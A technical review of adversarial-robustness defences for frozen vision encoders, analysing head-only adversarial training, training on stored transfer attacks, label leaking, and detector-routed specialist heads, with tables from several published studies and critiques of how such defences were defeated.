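The strongest evidence against training only the head comes from Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*. They ran adversarial training on CIFAR10 and Caltech256, which contains photographs of everyday objects in about 250 categories. Training used seven PGD steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, and testing used ten steps with the same budget.

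The experiments used three standard encoders. Two were trained on ImageNet labels: a ViT-B/16 and a Swin-B, a transformer that processes the image in small windows. The third was a ViT from CLIP, trained to match images to their captions. Its training data, LAION-2B, contains about two billion such pairs.

Besides training the head alone and training the whole network, they tried four kinds of *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains a small number of weights inside the encoder along with the head. One changes only the encoder's biases, the constants that its layers add to their outputs. Another adds trainable vectors, called prompts, to the input of every layer. LoRA adds small matrices to the attention layers, and adapters are small networks placed after existing layers. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

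| Weights trained | ViT, CIFAR10 | Swin, CIFAR10 | CLIP, CIFAR10 | ViT, Caltech256 | Swin, Caltech256 | CLIP, Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 0.21% | 1.62% | 0.00% | 0.50% | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Head and biases | 31.19% | 35.02% | 32.06% | 16.07% | 1.44% | 4.95% |
| Head and prompts | 31.40% | 35.12% | 24.87% | 9.89% | 18.36% | 4.86% |
| Head and LoRA | 47.68% | 47.67% | 41.01% | 1.07% | 0.28% | 4.86% |
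| Head and adapters | 29.13% | 32.83% | 28.51% | 10.94% | 10.27% | 6.60% |
| Whole network | 50.45% | 51.79% | 45.26% | 25.91% | 34.77% | 5.29% |

Training only the head never reached 2% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR10, a head that ignored the image and always answered "cat" would do better, scoring 10% on both clean and attacked images, because the ten classes are of equal size. The trained head can score below that because training minimizes a loss rather than the number of errors. Training can lower the loss by giving the right class a moderate probability on attacked images, even if another class always gets a slightly higher one.

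The head-only defence was also poor on clean images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR10 was 52.99% with the ViT, 42.13% with Swin and 74.88% with CLIP, but the CLIP model misclassified every attacked image in the test. Ten PGD steps are a fairly weak attack, but a stronger one could only have lowered accuracy on attacked images.

The encoder makes a large difference here, since the same linear heads scored between 35.81% and 54.47% on encoders with adversarial pretraining.

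All four kinds of parameter-efficient fine-tuning stayed under 20% on Caltech256, but some of these runs failed to train. With LoRA on Swin, accuracy was 0.29% on clean images and 0.28% under attack. With LoRA on CLIP, it was 4.86% on both, as one would expect if the model gave every image the same label. The other methods that changed only a few of CLIP's weights got less than 9% of clean Caltech256 images right, so their low scores under attack are weak evidence about its features. The CIFAR10 column is better evidence that CLIP's much larger dataset doesn't help, because training ran properly there and CLIP still did no better than the ImageNet ViT with most methods.

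The CIFAR10 results also show that the number of trainable weights matters less than where they are. Training a ViT-B's roughly 100,000 biases along with the head raised robust accuracy from 0.21% to 31.19%. LoRA added about 590,000 weights and reached 47.68%, close to the 50.45% from training the whole network. The head in the ETH Zurich trial had almost ten times as many trainable weights as LoRA, but they all came after the encoder, where they could not change the features. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different encoders and tasks.

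### Retraining one part of the network at a time

If the weakness comes from the encoder, we should be able to find out which layers are responsible. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on four convolutional networks: VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They divided each network into six modules at the points where it reduces the image's resolution. The last module is the classification head.

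The researchers first trained a whole network on clean images. Then they chose a cut-off point, gave the modules on one side of it new random weights, and retrained those modules adversarially while the rest stayed frozen. They also did the reverse, starting from an adversarially trained network and retraining part of it on clean images. Moving the cut-off through the network showed which modules the robustness depended on.

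The datasets were CIFAR10, full ImageNet and the ten-class Imagenette, which has 9,469 training images. On CIFAR10 and Imagenette, Siddiqui and Breuel trained with seven PGD steps at 8/255 and mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On ImageNet, they tested only ResNet-50, using a one-step version of adversarial training at 4/255 that requires less compute. They evaluated every network with 200 PGD steps.

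Retraining only the late modules did not make the networks robust on any of the three datasets, but retraining the early modules did on CIFAR10. When Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the test layer by layer on ResNet-18, robustness increased over the first seven layers and then levelled off. In the reverse experiment on CIFAR10, retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy.

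They also trained ResNet-18 with every combination of modules to check whether particular early and late modules had to work together. They found no such combination, and the early modules were still the important ones.

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient. Their ImageNet results support necessity better than sufficiency, because the middle modules also mattered and retraining the early ones alone was not enough. They report accuracies only in plots. All four networks are convolutional, so the exact cut-off points may not carry over to a vision transformer. Retraining only the late layers failed, which agrees with what Hua and colleagues found for linear heads on transformers.

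Plots of the features suggest why the late layers fail. In an ordinarily trained network, the features of attacked images already differed from those of clean images after the first block, and after the fourth the two groups hardly overlapped. The attacks produced features that clean images rarely produce, rather than copying the normal features of another class. This is compatible with the overlap argument, because S(x) and S(x′) can overlap at a vector that no clean image of either class produces.

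### Whether a larger head could help

A larger head can help if the sets of reachable features don't overlap but no flat boundary can separate them. This may be why the three-layer head in the ETH Zurich trial succeeded at small ε after the linear one had failed. Rando and colleagues did not report results for sizes in between, so it is unclear how much of the extra capacity the task needed.

The block-wise experiments are a much harder test of the same idea at larger budgets. Siddiqui and Breuel retrained everything after the first two modules of ResNet-50, which was in effect a very large head. It contained most of the network's weights and could learn new features from the output of the early layers, but the network was still not robust on ImageNet. Hua and colleagues used only linear heads, so their near-zero scores don't rule out that a larger head would do somewhat better at 8/255,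 but these two results make a large improvement unlikely.

It may be more useful to give the head features from more layers. Two images collide only if every feature the head receives is the same for both, so adding features from earlier layers can remove collisions but never create them. The DINO head takes features from the last four layers, and Rando and colleagues suggest including more in future work. The attacker can also attack the added features, so fewer exact collisions might not lead to much higher robust accuracy.

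Mousavi and colleagues' 2026 speech experiments give an idea of how much the head and the encoder each contribute. The researchers used three large speech encoders and, for each task, trained a linear head on a weighted mixture of the encoder's layers. The attacks changed the recording by at most about 3% of its overall size, and an answer counted as robust only if it survived four different attacks.

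With the original encoders and ordinary heads, robust accuracy was below 8% on every task. Retraining the encoders to make their features less sensitive to attacks raised robust accuracy by 44 to 49 points on average, still with ordinary heads. Adversarial training of the head added another 6 to 7 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. Even on the retrained encoders, then, the head accounted for a small part of the total gain. The main comparison does not include adversarial head training on the original encoders, and images may behave differently from speech.

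## Training the head on stored attacks from a fixed model

Adversarial training of the head takes a lot of compute because the defender has to attack the head again after every update. The defender can use less by computing the attacked images once, on a fixed model, and training the head on those. When Rando and colleagues did this, average accuracy under attack rose from 24.0% to 87.3%. However, they computed every attack, for both training and testing, on a model without the defence.

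### Why researchers began using other models' attacks

The method is a reduced version of ensemble adversarial training, which was developed after an earlier defence failed on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) adversarially trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, on one-step attacks because many-step attacks required too much computation. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255, the training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.8 points. But a many-step version of the same attack reduced the network's accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without the defence.

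*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained the failure. A one-step attack relies on the loss being roughly linear around the image. Training lowers the loss on whatever images the attack produces, and a flexible network can do this without becoming robust. It can curve its loss surface sharply around each image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the attack produces harmless images. Tramèr and colleagues call this a *degenerate minimum*, a form of gradient masking that the training itself creates.

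The adversarially trained Inception v3 network showed several signs of gradient masking. On an ordinary copy of the network, a one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached, but on the adversarially trained copy it reached only 7%. Adding a small random step before computing the gradient, to escape the sharply curved region, lowered the trained network's accuracy under the one-step attack from 73.4% to 35.2%. One-step attacks computed on Inception v4 also did more damage than those computed on the defended network itself.

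To fix this, they took some of the attacks from other networks. Training doesn't change those networks' weights, so it can't weaken their attacks. They attacked half the images in each batch, rotating the source of the attacks between the network in training and a few fixed ones.

The table shows their results for a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, at a budget of 16/256. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any transfer attack. These attacks came from three networks they had not used in training.

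| Training images | Clean | One-step white-box attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Clean and the network's own one-step attacks | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| The same, plus attacks from two fixed networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Adding the fixed networks raised accuracy under transfer attacks by 7.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. It did not protect against stronger white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that many-step attacks succeeded about as often as against Kurakin's network.

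The protection against transfer attacks didn't last either. The larger network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences. But in a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that a newer transfer attack by Wu and colleagues had cut the network's accuracy to 22%. They also wrote that adversarial training with many-step attacks had superseded their method.

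Their theory had allowed for this. It bounds the expected loss R* under a new attack using the average loss R̂ on the N attacked training images. With probability at least 1 − η,

$$R^* \;\le\; \hat R + \mathrm{disc} + 2\,\mathcal{R}_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\eta)}{N}}\right).$$

The term 𝓡_N measures how flexible the class of models is, and it shrinks as the training set grows. The term disc measures how different the new attack is from the training attacks. Any two models in the class agree on some fraction of the images from each attack, and disc is the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs of models. A small head on a frozen encoder isn't very flexible, so with enough training images, disc is the main unknown. The bound gives little assurance against an attacker who designs an attack to differ from the stored ones.

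### The head-only procedure

For a system with a frozen encoder, the procedure is:

1. Choose a fixed model that solves the same task, called the *surrogate*.
2. Run PGD against the surrogate on every training image.
3. Run the clean and attacked images through the encoder and store both sets of features.
4. For each batch, choose between the clean images and their attacked versions with equal probability.
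5. Update the head on that batch and go on to the next, without recomputing any attack.

Because the surrogate is fixed and the encoder is frozen, the features can be computed once and stored, provided that training doesn't also crop or recolour the images at random. Rando and colleagues don't mention doing this. Their 93,600 training images, with 1,536 features each, would take up about 575 MB for the clean set and another 575 MB for the attacked set. Adversarial training of the head with seven PGD steps and five epochs needs 35 attack steps per image, while training on stored features needs only seven, regardless of the number of epochs.

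Rando and colleagues used a single surrogate, so despite the name, their method does not use an ensemble in the ordinary sense. The MNIST experiments in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* provide some precedent for using only one. For three of four small networks, adding attacks from one fixed model to the training data lowered the error under the worst transfer attack, in one case from 29.3% to 17.2%. For the fourth, the error rose from 32.5% to 38.6%. Using three fixed models instead of one lowered the 17.2% error to 14.5% and the 38.6% error to 29.8%.

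More importantly, the head-only version never generates attacks against the head it is training. Tramèr and colleagues included some attacks on the current network in their training data, so those attacks adapted as the network changed.

In this setting, saving computation is a better reason to store attacks than avoiding the degenerate minimum, which is the reason Rando and colleagues give for trying the method. The degenerate minimum probably doesn't explain why their adversarially trained head collapsed at larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem for one-step attacks and mention stronger attacks such as PGD as another way to avoid it, and Rando and colleagues had already used PGD. A linear head can also do little to change the loss surface, because the frozen encoder determines most of its shape.

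### Results on the nine-class task

Rando and colleagues trained three heads this way, each on PGD images with a different budget. The test attacks below come from the undefended ViT-S/16 classifier, except in the ViT-B/16 row. The two averages at the bottom are recalculated from the other rows.

| Test images | No defence | Trained at ε = 0.001 | Trained at ε = 0.03 | Trained at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
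| Clean | 97.3% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 89.2% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 90.3% | 93.2% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 1.5% | 13.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 3.1% | 12.3% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1% | 55.4% | 86.6% | 80.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03, from DINO ViT-B/16 | 7.7% | 13.7% | 66.0% | 51.6% |
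| Average of the eight attacks | 24.0% | 35.2% | 87.3% | 83.1% |
| Average without ε = 0.001 | 2.1% | 15.9% | 85.8% | 80.2% |

The head trained at 0.03 has the best average, and Rando and colleagues report this result in their conclusion. It raises the plain average over the eight attacks from 24.0% to 87.3%. The undefended average is as high as 24.0% only because two of the attacks use ε = 0.001, which barely harms the undefended classifier. On the six larger attacks, the defence raises the average from about 2% to about 86%, a bigger gain than the one over all eight.

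The defence helps little at ε = 0.001. The head trained at ε = 0.03 gains 2.4 points under PGD and 1.6 under FGSM, both less than the 4.0 points it loses on clean images. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how common larger attacks are.

Training at 0.001 leaves clean accuracy unchanged but gives almost no protection against PGD at larger budgets. It still raises accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner images from 0.1% to 55.4%. This attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so many of its images probably lie just across the old head's decision boundary, and even a slightly different boundary would classify them correctly. Stored Carlini-Wagner images are therefore a particularly easy test for a new head.

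### What the averages measure

Rando and colleagues describe the attacks in the table as black-box because the attacker uses the undefended classifier and has no access to the new head. They left adaptive attacks to future work, so the 87.3% is an average over static attacks only.

The difference between static and adaptive attacks matters here because training on stored attacks teaches the head to classify only two feature vectors per image correctly, the clean one and one attacked one. Adversarial training keeps searching S(x), the set of features that an attacker can produce from one image, for vectors that the current head misclassifies. A larger head had collapsed under adversarial training on the same encoder at the same ε of 0.03, so 98.7% on attacks of the stored kind reflects an easier problem.

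The accuracies in the table can't be robust accuracies, because robust accuracy never rises as the attack budget grows. The head trained at 0.1 gets 90.1% right under PGD at 0.03 but 98.7% at 0.1.

The table also shows that the head trained at 0.03 can't have a robust accuracy above 66.0% at that budget, because the ViT-B/16 images stay within the budget and already fool it 34.0% of the time. The true figure is probably much lower, because even linear heads trained on attacks that were recomputed throughout training scored below 2% at 8/255 in tests by Hua and colleagues.

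Tramèr and colleagues kept the networks that supplied training attacks separate from those that supplied test attacks. By that standard, only the ViT-B/16 row is a proper transfer test, because the other seven attacks come from the undefended version of the system the surrogate was meant to imitate. The improvement on that row, from 7.7% to 66.0%, is large but well short of 87.3%. It was also measured with only one attack method and one closely related encoder. Methods designed to transfer better, like those that later defeated Tramèr's network, might lower the 66.0% further.

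### Why attacked images are easier than clean ones

The head trained at 0.03 classifies 98.7% of PGD images correctly but only 93.3% of clean ones. On the 3,600 validation images, that is about 47 errors under attack and about 241 without it. So the head misclassifies at least 190 or so images when they are clean but classifies them correctly after the attack, which is far too many for sampling error to explain.

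Rando and colleagues don't discuss the reversal. The likely explanation is that PGD leaves a regular trace in the features and that the trace depends on the true class. For a linear surrogate trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the features z is

$$\nabla_z L = \sum_k p_k\, w_k \;-\; w_y ,$$

where p_k is the probability that the surrogate gives to class k, w_k is that class's weight vector and y is the true class. Suppose that the picture shows a dog and the attack has made the surrogate almost certain that it shows a cat. The gradient is then close to w_cat − w_dog. PGD tries to push the features further in that direction, as far as the encoder and the budget allow, even though the surrogate is already wrong.

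The surrogate never changes, so every attack on a dog image pushes its features away from the same vector, w_dog. If the push is large enough to make the features unlike those of any clean image, a new head can learn to treat the push as evidence for "dog". The formula is exact, but this explanation of what the trained head does is an inference.

The ViT-B/16 result supports the idea that the head learned to recognise attacks from one particular source. The undefended classifier gets 7.7% of the ViT-B/16 images right, compared with 0.0% of its own PGD images, so the ViT-B/16 images are less harmful to it. The defended head, however, does worse on the ViT-B/16 images, with 66.0% accuracy compared with 98.7% on the others. Another sign is that a head trained only on attacked images at 0.03 got less than 1% of clean images right, far below the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes.

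### Earlier evidence of label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and called it *label leaking*. Their network, when trained and tested on FGSM images, did much better on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute the change to each image, and they believed the change was simple enough for the network to recognise and infer the label from. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack doesn't.

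By their account, the ETH Zurich head shouldn't have this problem. PGD is iterative, and they found that the effect disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because many steps give more varied results. But their network changed throughout training, and so did the attacks on it. With a fixed surrogate, even a many-step attack may leave a consistent pattern.

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that a head trained on stored attacks could learn an easy pattern in the perturbations. Yu, Zhang and colleagues took perturbations computed against a fixed, trained network, separated them from the images and labelled each with the true class of its image. A linear model could fit 91.5% of the labels from the perturbations alone, but only 49.9% from the clean images. A two-layer network fitted 99.9% and 70.1%, respectively. These are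 training accuracies, and the models worked on pixels, so the results show that the perturbations contain an easy pattern but not that the DINO head used it.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), which introduced the attack method that Yu and colleagues tested, shows that a network can rely on such a pattern. In one experiment, 250 PGD steps against a fixed network changed pictures of dogs so that the network classified them as cats. A new network trained on these pictures, with the label "dog", then classified clean pictures of cats as dogs because it had learned the cat-like features in the perturbation. In the ETH Zurich procedure, the clean half of the training data would prevent most such errors, which may be why clean accuracy fell by only 4 points.

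Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing test attacks without the true label, for example from the model's own prediction. That would change little here, because the undefended classifier's prediction is the true label for 97.3% of clean images. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports label leaking from one-step attacks that did not use the true labels, and argues that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training. Attacks from several new encoders would be a better check, since the head could not have learned their traces.

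### Attackers the defence can still stop

Some attackers do rely on public models and never compute an attack on the system itself. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, designed a defence for exactly this case. They assume that the attacker:

- can compute attacks on any public model for the same task, using any known method
- can't train or fine-tune a model
- can't send the system the many queries needed to find an attack by trial and error

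Under these assumptions, they trained whole networks on transfer attacks from a few public models and tested them with 11 attack methods on 24 public models. On ImageNet, accuracy under the worst combination of attack method and public model was about 62%, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture. Clean accuracy was 78.6%, 1.8 points below the undefended network. Training against fixed attacks can therefore work well when the attacker is this limited.

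Their results also suggest using more than one surrogate. In a smaller experiment, they trained four networks, each against PGD images from one public model. When the defender chose among the four at random with optimal probabilities, and the attacker also chose a source optimally, accuracy was 73.0%. A single network trained on all four sources scored between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on which source the attack came from. The choice of sources mattered most when they had different training procedures, such as ordinary and adversarial training. Rando and colleagues left combinations of surrogates to future work, and a head might gain less from them than a whole network does.

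The assumptions are harder to defend for a frozen public encoder because an attacker can download nearly all of the target's weights, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues keep all of them secret. The attacker can then train a substitute linear head with very little computation, or attack the encoder alone, which doesn't require a head. Rando and colleagues did not test the defended head against either kind of attack.

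The defence is more likely to work against an attacker who reuses images that already fooled the undefended classifier, or who runs a standard attack on a public classifier built on the same encoder without adjusting the attack. Such attackers exist, and stopping them may be worth the modest effort of training the head. An attacker who suspects the defence is in use can train a similar head by the same published method and attack that instead.

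## Sending suspected attacks to a specialised head

The third defence that Rando and colleagues tried uses a detector to send each image to one of two heads, one for clean images and one for attacked images. Training a single head on both kinds together had lowered its clean accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%, but this defence kept clean accuracy at 96.9%. It correctly classified 99.5% of images attacked with PGD, the attack it was built for, but only 5.7% of those attacked with Carlini-Wagner.

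### One encoder, a detector and two heads

The detector and both heads are linear layers that take the same 1,536 features from the frozen encoder as input. The ordinary head trains on clean images. The specialised head trains only on attacked images, labelled with their true classes, and the detector learns to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. The three layers have about 31,000 weights in total, so they add almost no computation to that of the encoder.

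The system handles a new image in three steps:

1. Run the image through the encoder once.
2. Use the detector to estimate the probability that someone has attacked the image.
3. Classify the features with the attacked-image head if that probability is above 50%, and with the ordinary head otherwise.

The idea came from plots in which Rando and colleagues compared DINO's features for clean ImageNet images with its features for versions attacked by PGD at ε = 0.03. The attacked images formed their own groups, close to the clean images of the same true class. If the full feature space has the same structure, a detector can find the attacked images and a new head can recover their classes. The plots show only two dimensions and one attack budget, so the accuracy of the trained layers is better evidence.

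### What the detector recognises

Rando and colleagues trained three detectors, each on PGD images with a different budget, and tested them on attacks computed on the undefended classifier.

| Test attack | Detector trained at ε = 0.001 | Trained at ε = 0.03 | Trained at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 58.2% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 73.4% | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 74.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
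| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 59.0% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 75.7% | 99.6% | 96.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 75.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 72.5% | 56.5% | 50.3% |

The scores of 50.0% suggest that half the test images were clean, since a detector that flagged no images would then score exactly 50%.

The detector trained at a budget of 0.03 is almost perfect on PGD and FGSM attacks at that budget or above, but almost useless at 0.001. Missing the attacks at 0.001 does little harm, because the ordinary head still classifies about 89% of those images correctly. Missing Carlini-Wagner images is much worse, because the ordinary head misclassifies 99.9% of them. The detector probably misses them because their changes are smaller than the ones it was trained on.

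A detector can also miss a weaker version of the attack it was trained on. The detector trained at 0.1 scores 81.4% on PGD at 0.03, a budget at which the undefended classifier scores 0.0%. Rando and colleagues tested no budget between 0.001 and 0.03. An attack in that range may be strong enough to fool the ordinary head but too weak to trigger the detector trained at 0.03.

### The head for attacked images

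The specialised heads are very accurate on the images they trained on. The table gives their accuracy without the detector.

| Head trained on | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 97.53% | 89.17% | 0.00% | 0.08% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 96.78% | 93.58% | 1.08% | 1.22% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 0.61% | 2.22% | 99.86% | 99.25% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.31% | 1.75% | 99.50% | 99.64% |

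The head trained at 0.03 gets 99.86% on its own attack and 0.61% on clean images, or about 22 of the 3,600. A head that had learned to recognise dogs and cats despite the perturbation would do far better on clean images. This head probably relies on the trace that PGD leaves in the features, and clean images have no such trace. The heads trained on stored attacks seem to rely on it too.

The two heads are therefore useful only if the detector sends each image to the right one.

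### End-to-end results

These are the results for the whole system when the detector and the attacked-image head train at the same budget. The last attack comes from the larger DINO encoder, ViT-B/16. The averages at the bottom cover the eight attack rows.

| Test images | Both trained at ε = 0.001 | Both trained at ε = 0.03 | Both trained at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
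| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 92.9% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 1.1% | 99.5% | 62.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 93.3% | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 26.6% | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 20.6% | 70.7% | 66.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 71.0% | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03, from ViT-B/16 | 25.6% | 43.3% | 18.1% |
| Average of the eight attacks | 41.5% | 72.6% | 62.4% |

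The best version averages 72.6% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for the single head trained on stored attacks. Most of the difference comes from Carlini-Wagner images. Much of the rest comes from attacks from ViT-B/16, on which the best version scores 43.3% and the single head scores 66.0%. Since those images are within the 0.03 budget, the system's robust accuracy at that budget can't be above 43.3%.

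Rando and colleagues report that clean accuracy falls by at most 0.4 points from the undefended classifier's 97.3%. The ordinary head scores 97.53% in the detailed results, so adding the switch lowers accuracy by closer to 0.6 points. The 97.4% in the last column is not an improvement over having no defence.

### The cost of a false alarm

Let q be the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags as attacked. With the attacked-image head trained at 0.03, clean accuracy is roughly

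$$A_{\text{clean}} \approx (1-q)\cdot 97.5\% + q\cdot 0.6\% .$$

Each percentage point of false alarms therefore lowers clean accuracy by almost a full point. The formula assumes that each head is as accurate on the images it receives as on those it doesn't.

Rando and colleagues don't report q, but they tested all nine pairings of detector and head, so it can be worked out from their results. Pairing the detector trained at 0.001 with the head trained at 0.03 gave 51.8% clean accuracy. Solving for q gives

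$$q \approx \frac{97.53 - 51.81}{97.53 - 0.61} \approx 47\% .$$

This detector sends nearly half of clean images to the wrong head. For the detector trained at 0.03, where clean accuracy was 96.92%, the same calculation gives a q of about 0.6%, or 23 of 3,600 images.

The system trained at 0.001 reaches 96.9% clean accuracy despite its poor detector. Its attacked-image head classifies 96.78% of clean images correctly, so sending a clean image to the wrong head barely reduces accuracy. A user who saw only the clean accuracy might think the two detectors were equally good.

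Knowing q also gives the share of attacked images that the detector catches, t. If half the test images were clean, the detector's accuracy is the average of t and 1 − q, so

$$t = 2 \times \text{detector accuracy} - (1-q).$$

The detector trained at 0.03 sends about 99.6% of PGD images at the same budget to the attacked-image head, but only 14% of Carlini-Wagner images. Even a perfect attacked-image head could therefore classify only about 14% of the Carlini-Wagner images correctly. The actual head is right on about two-fifths of the images it receives, which gives the measured accuracy of 5.7%.

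These estimates agree with other results from the study. The detector trained at 0.1 should catch about 63% of PGD images at 0.03. Pairing it with the head trained at 0.03 should then give 62.8% accuracy, which is what Rando and colleagues measured. For FGSM at 0.03, the predicted and measured accuracies are both 78.3%.

The failure on ViT-B/16 attacks has a different cause. Replacing the detector trained at 0.03 with the one trained at 0.001, which flags far more clean and slightly altered images, improves accuracy only from 43.3% to 44.1%. The detector probably catches most of these images, and the head trained on attacks from the smaller encoder misclassifies more than half of them.

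A false-alarm rate of 0.6% can still matter when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers use the PGD attack at 0.03 to alter 100 of 100,000 images. The detector catches nearly all 100 but also flags about 630 clean images, and the specialised head then misclassifies almost all of those clean images. Sending flagged images to the specialised head therefore reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about one image in 160, although an error caused by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary one.

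The switch also gives an attacker who knows about it a second way to cause an error. Besides evading the detector and fooling the ordinary head, the attacker can set off the detector with an otherwise harmless image, which then goes to a head that classifies only 0.6% of clean images correctly. Rando and colleagues did not test such an attacker, but other researchers had already run adaptive attacks on similar defences.

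### An earlier ensemble of specialists

Five years earlier, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) had used a different form of specialised classifier in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*. They trained each network on a subset of the classes, using only clean images. To choose the subsets, they attacked images with FGSM and counted how often each true class was mistaken for each of the others. The errors were concentrated in a few classes, so for each true class they made one subset of the classes that accounted for at least 80% of its errors and another of all the remaining classes.

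A ten-class task has 20 such subsets, each with its own network, and a generalist trained on all ten classes brings the total to 21. The subsets form ten pairs, and every class belongs to exactly one subset in each pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all 11 agree on a class, the system averages their outputs, and the resulting confidence is usually very high. Otherwise it averages all 21 outputs, which lowers the confidence. The system can refuse to classify images whose confidence falls below a threshold.

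An image that makes one network confuse a dog with a cat should not fool a specialist that has never learned the class "cat". At least one vote then goes to another class, and the system rejects the image. With no unanimous class, at most 10 of the 21 networks can vote for any one class, so its average probability should be at most about 10/21, or 48%. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues prove a similar limit of slightly over 50% in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) and use it to justify a fixed threshold of 50%. Their proof assumes that networks give almost no probability to a class they don't vote for.

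Abbasi and Gagné tested the ensemble on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three kinds of attack, all computed on a separate network. The ensemble's confidence was below 50% for most of the attacked images it misclassified, so the threshold would reject them. On CIFAR-10, the threshold would also reject some clean images that the ensemble classified correctly.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated the ensemble on MNIST the same year. They chose a random wrong class y* for each image and looked for a small change that would make every network able to vote for y* do so:

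$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j:\, y^*\in U_j} J\big(F_j(x'),\,y^*\big).$$

F_j is one of the networks, U_j is the set of classes it knows, and J is small when the network chooses y*. The attack was run on the images, out of 100 drawn from the test set, that the ensemble had classified correctly. It succeeded on all of them, and the ensemble voted unanimously for the wrong answer each time.

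The attack needed an average Euclidean distortion of 2.50 against the ensemble, 81.2% more than against a single classifier. This comparison may overstate the ensemble's benefit, because the single-classifier figure appears to be the 1.38 from another experiment in the same study, where the attacker could aim for any wrong class, which is easier than aiming for a chosen one. When the random target was a class that the true one was often confused with, the distortion averaged only 1.86, although Abbasi and Gagné had designed the ensemble for those confusions.

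Abbasi and colleagues reported in 2020 that white-box attacks succeeded much less often against the specialists than against a single network or an ordinary ensemble. They argue that the specialists' gradients point towards different wrong classes, which makes it hard for an attack to get the specialists to agree. Their argument concerns an attacker who follows the gradient of the ensemble's averaged output. The attack by He and colleagues avoids this problem by pushing all the relevant networks towards the same class from the start.

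He and colleagues also combined three detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR-10, they evaded all three at once, and the average distortion rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. Images made to evade one detector often evaded another. For example, 96% of those made against a detector that read the pixels also evaded one that measured how typical the final features were.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows about them

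The closest precedent for the ETH Zurich detector is a method by Metzen and colleagues, one of ten tested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). It attaches a small network to the inner layers of an image classifier and trains it to separate clean features from attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of images attacked with FGSM or another simple method. Against a Carlini-Wagner attack that took no account of the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones.

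They then attacked the classifier and the detector together by treating them as one classifier with an extra class, "attacked". Let Z_i be the classifier's score for class i, and let D be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags an image. The score for the extra class is

$$Z_{N+1}(x) = \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_{i\le N} Z_i(x).$$

When D and the largest ordinary score are both positive, the extra class has the highest score. An attacker can therefore run the usual Carlini-Wagner attack towards any ordinary class, and if it succeeds, it both fools the classifier and evades the detector. This attack completely defeated Metzen's detector. The average distortion rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes remained invisible.

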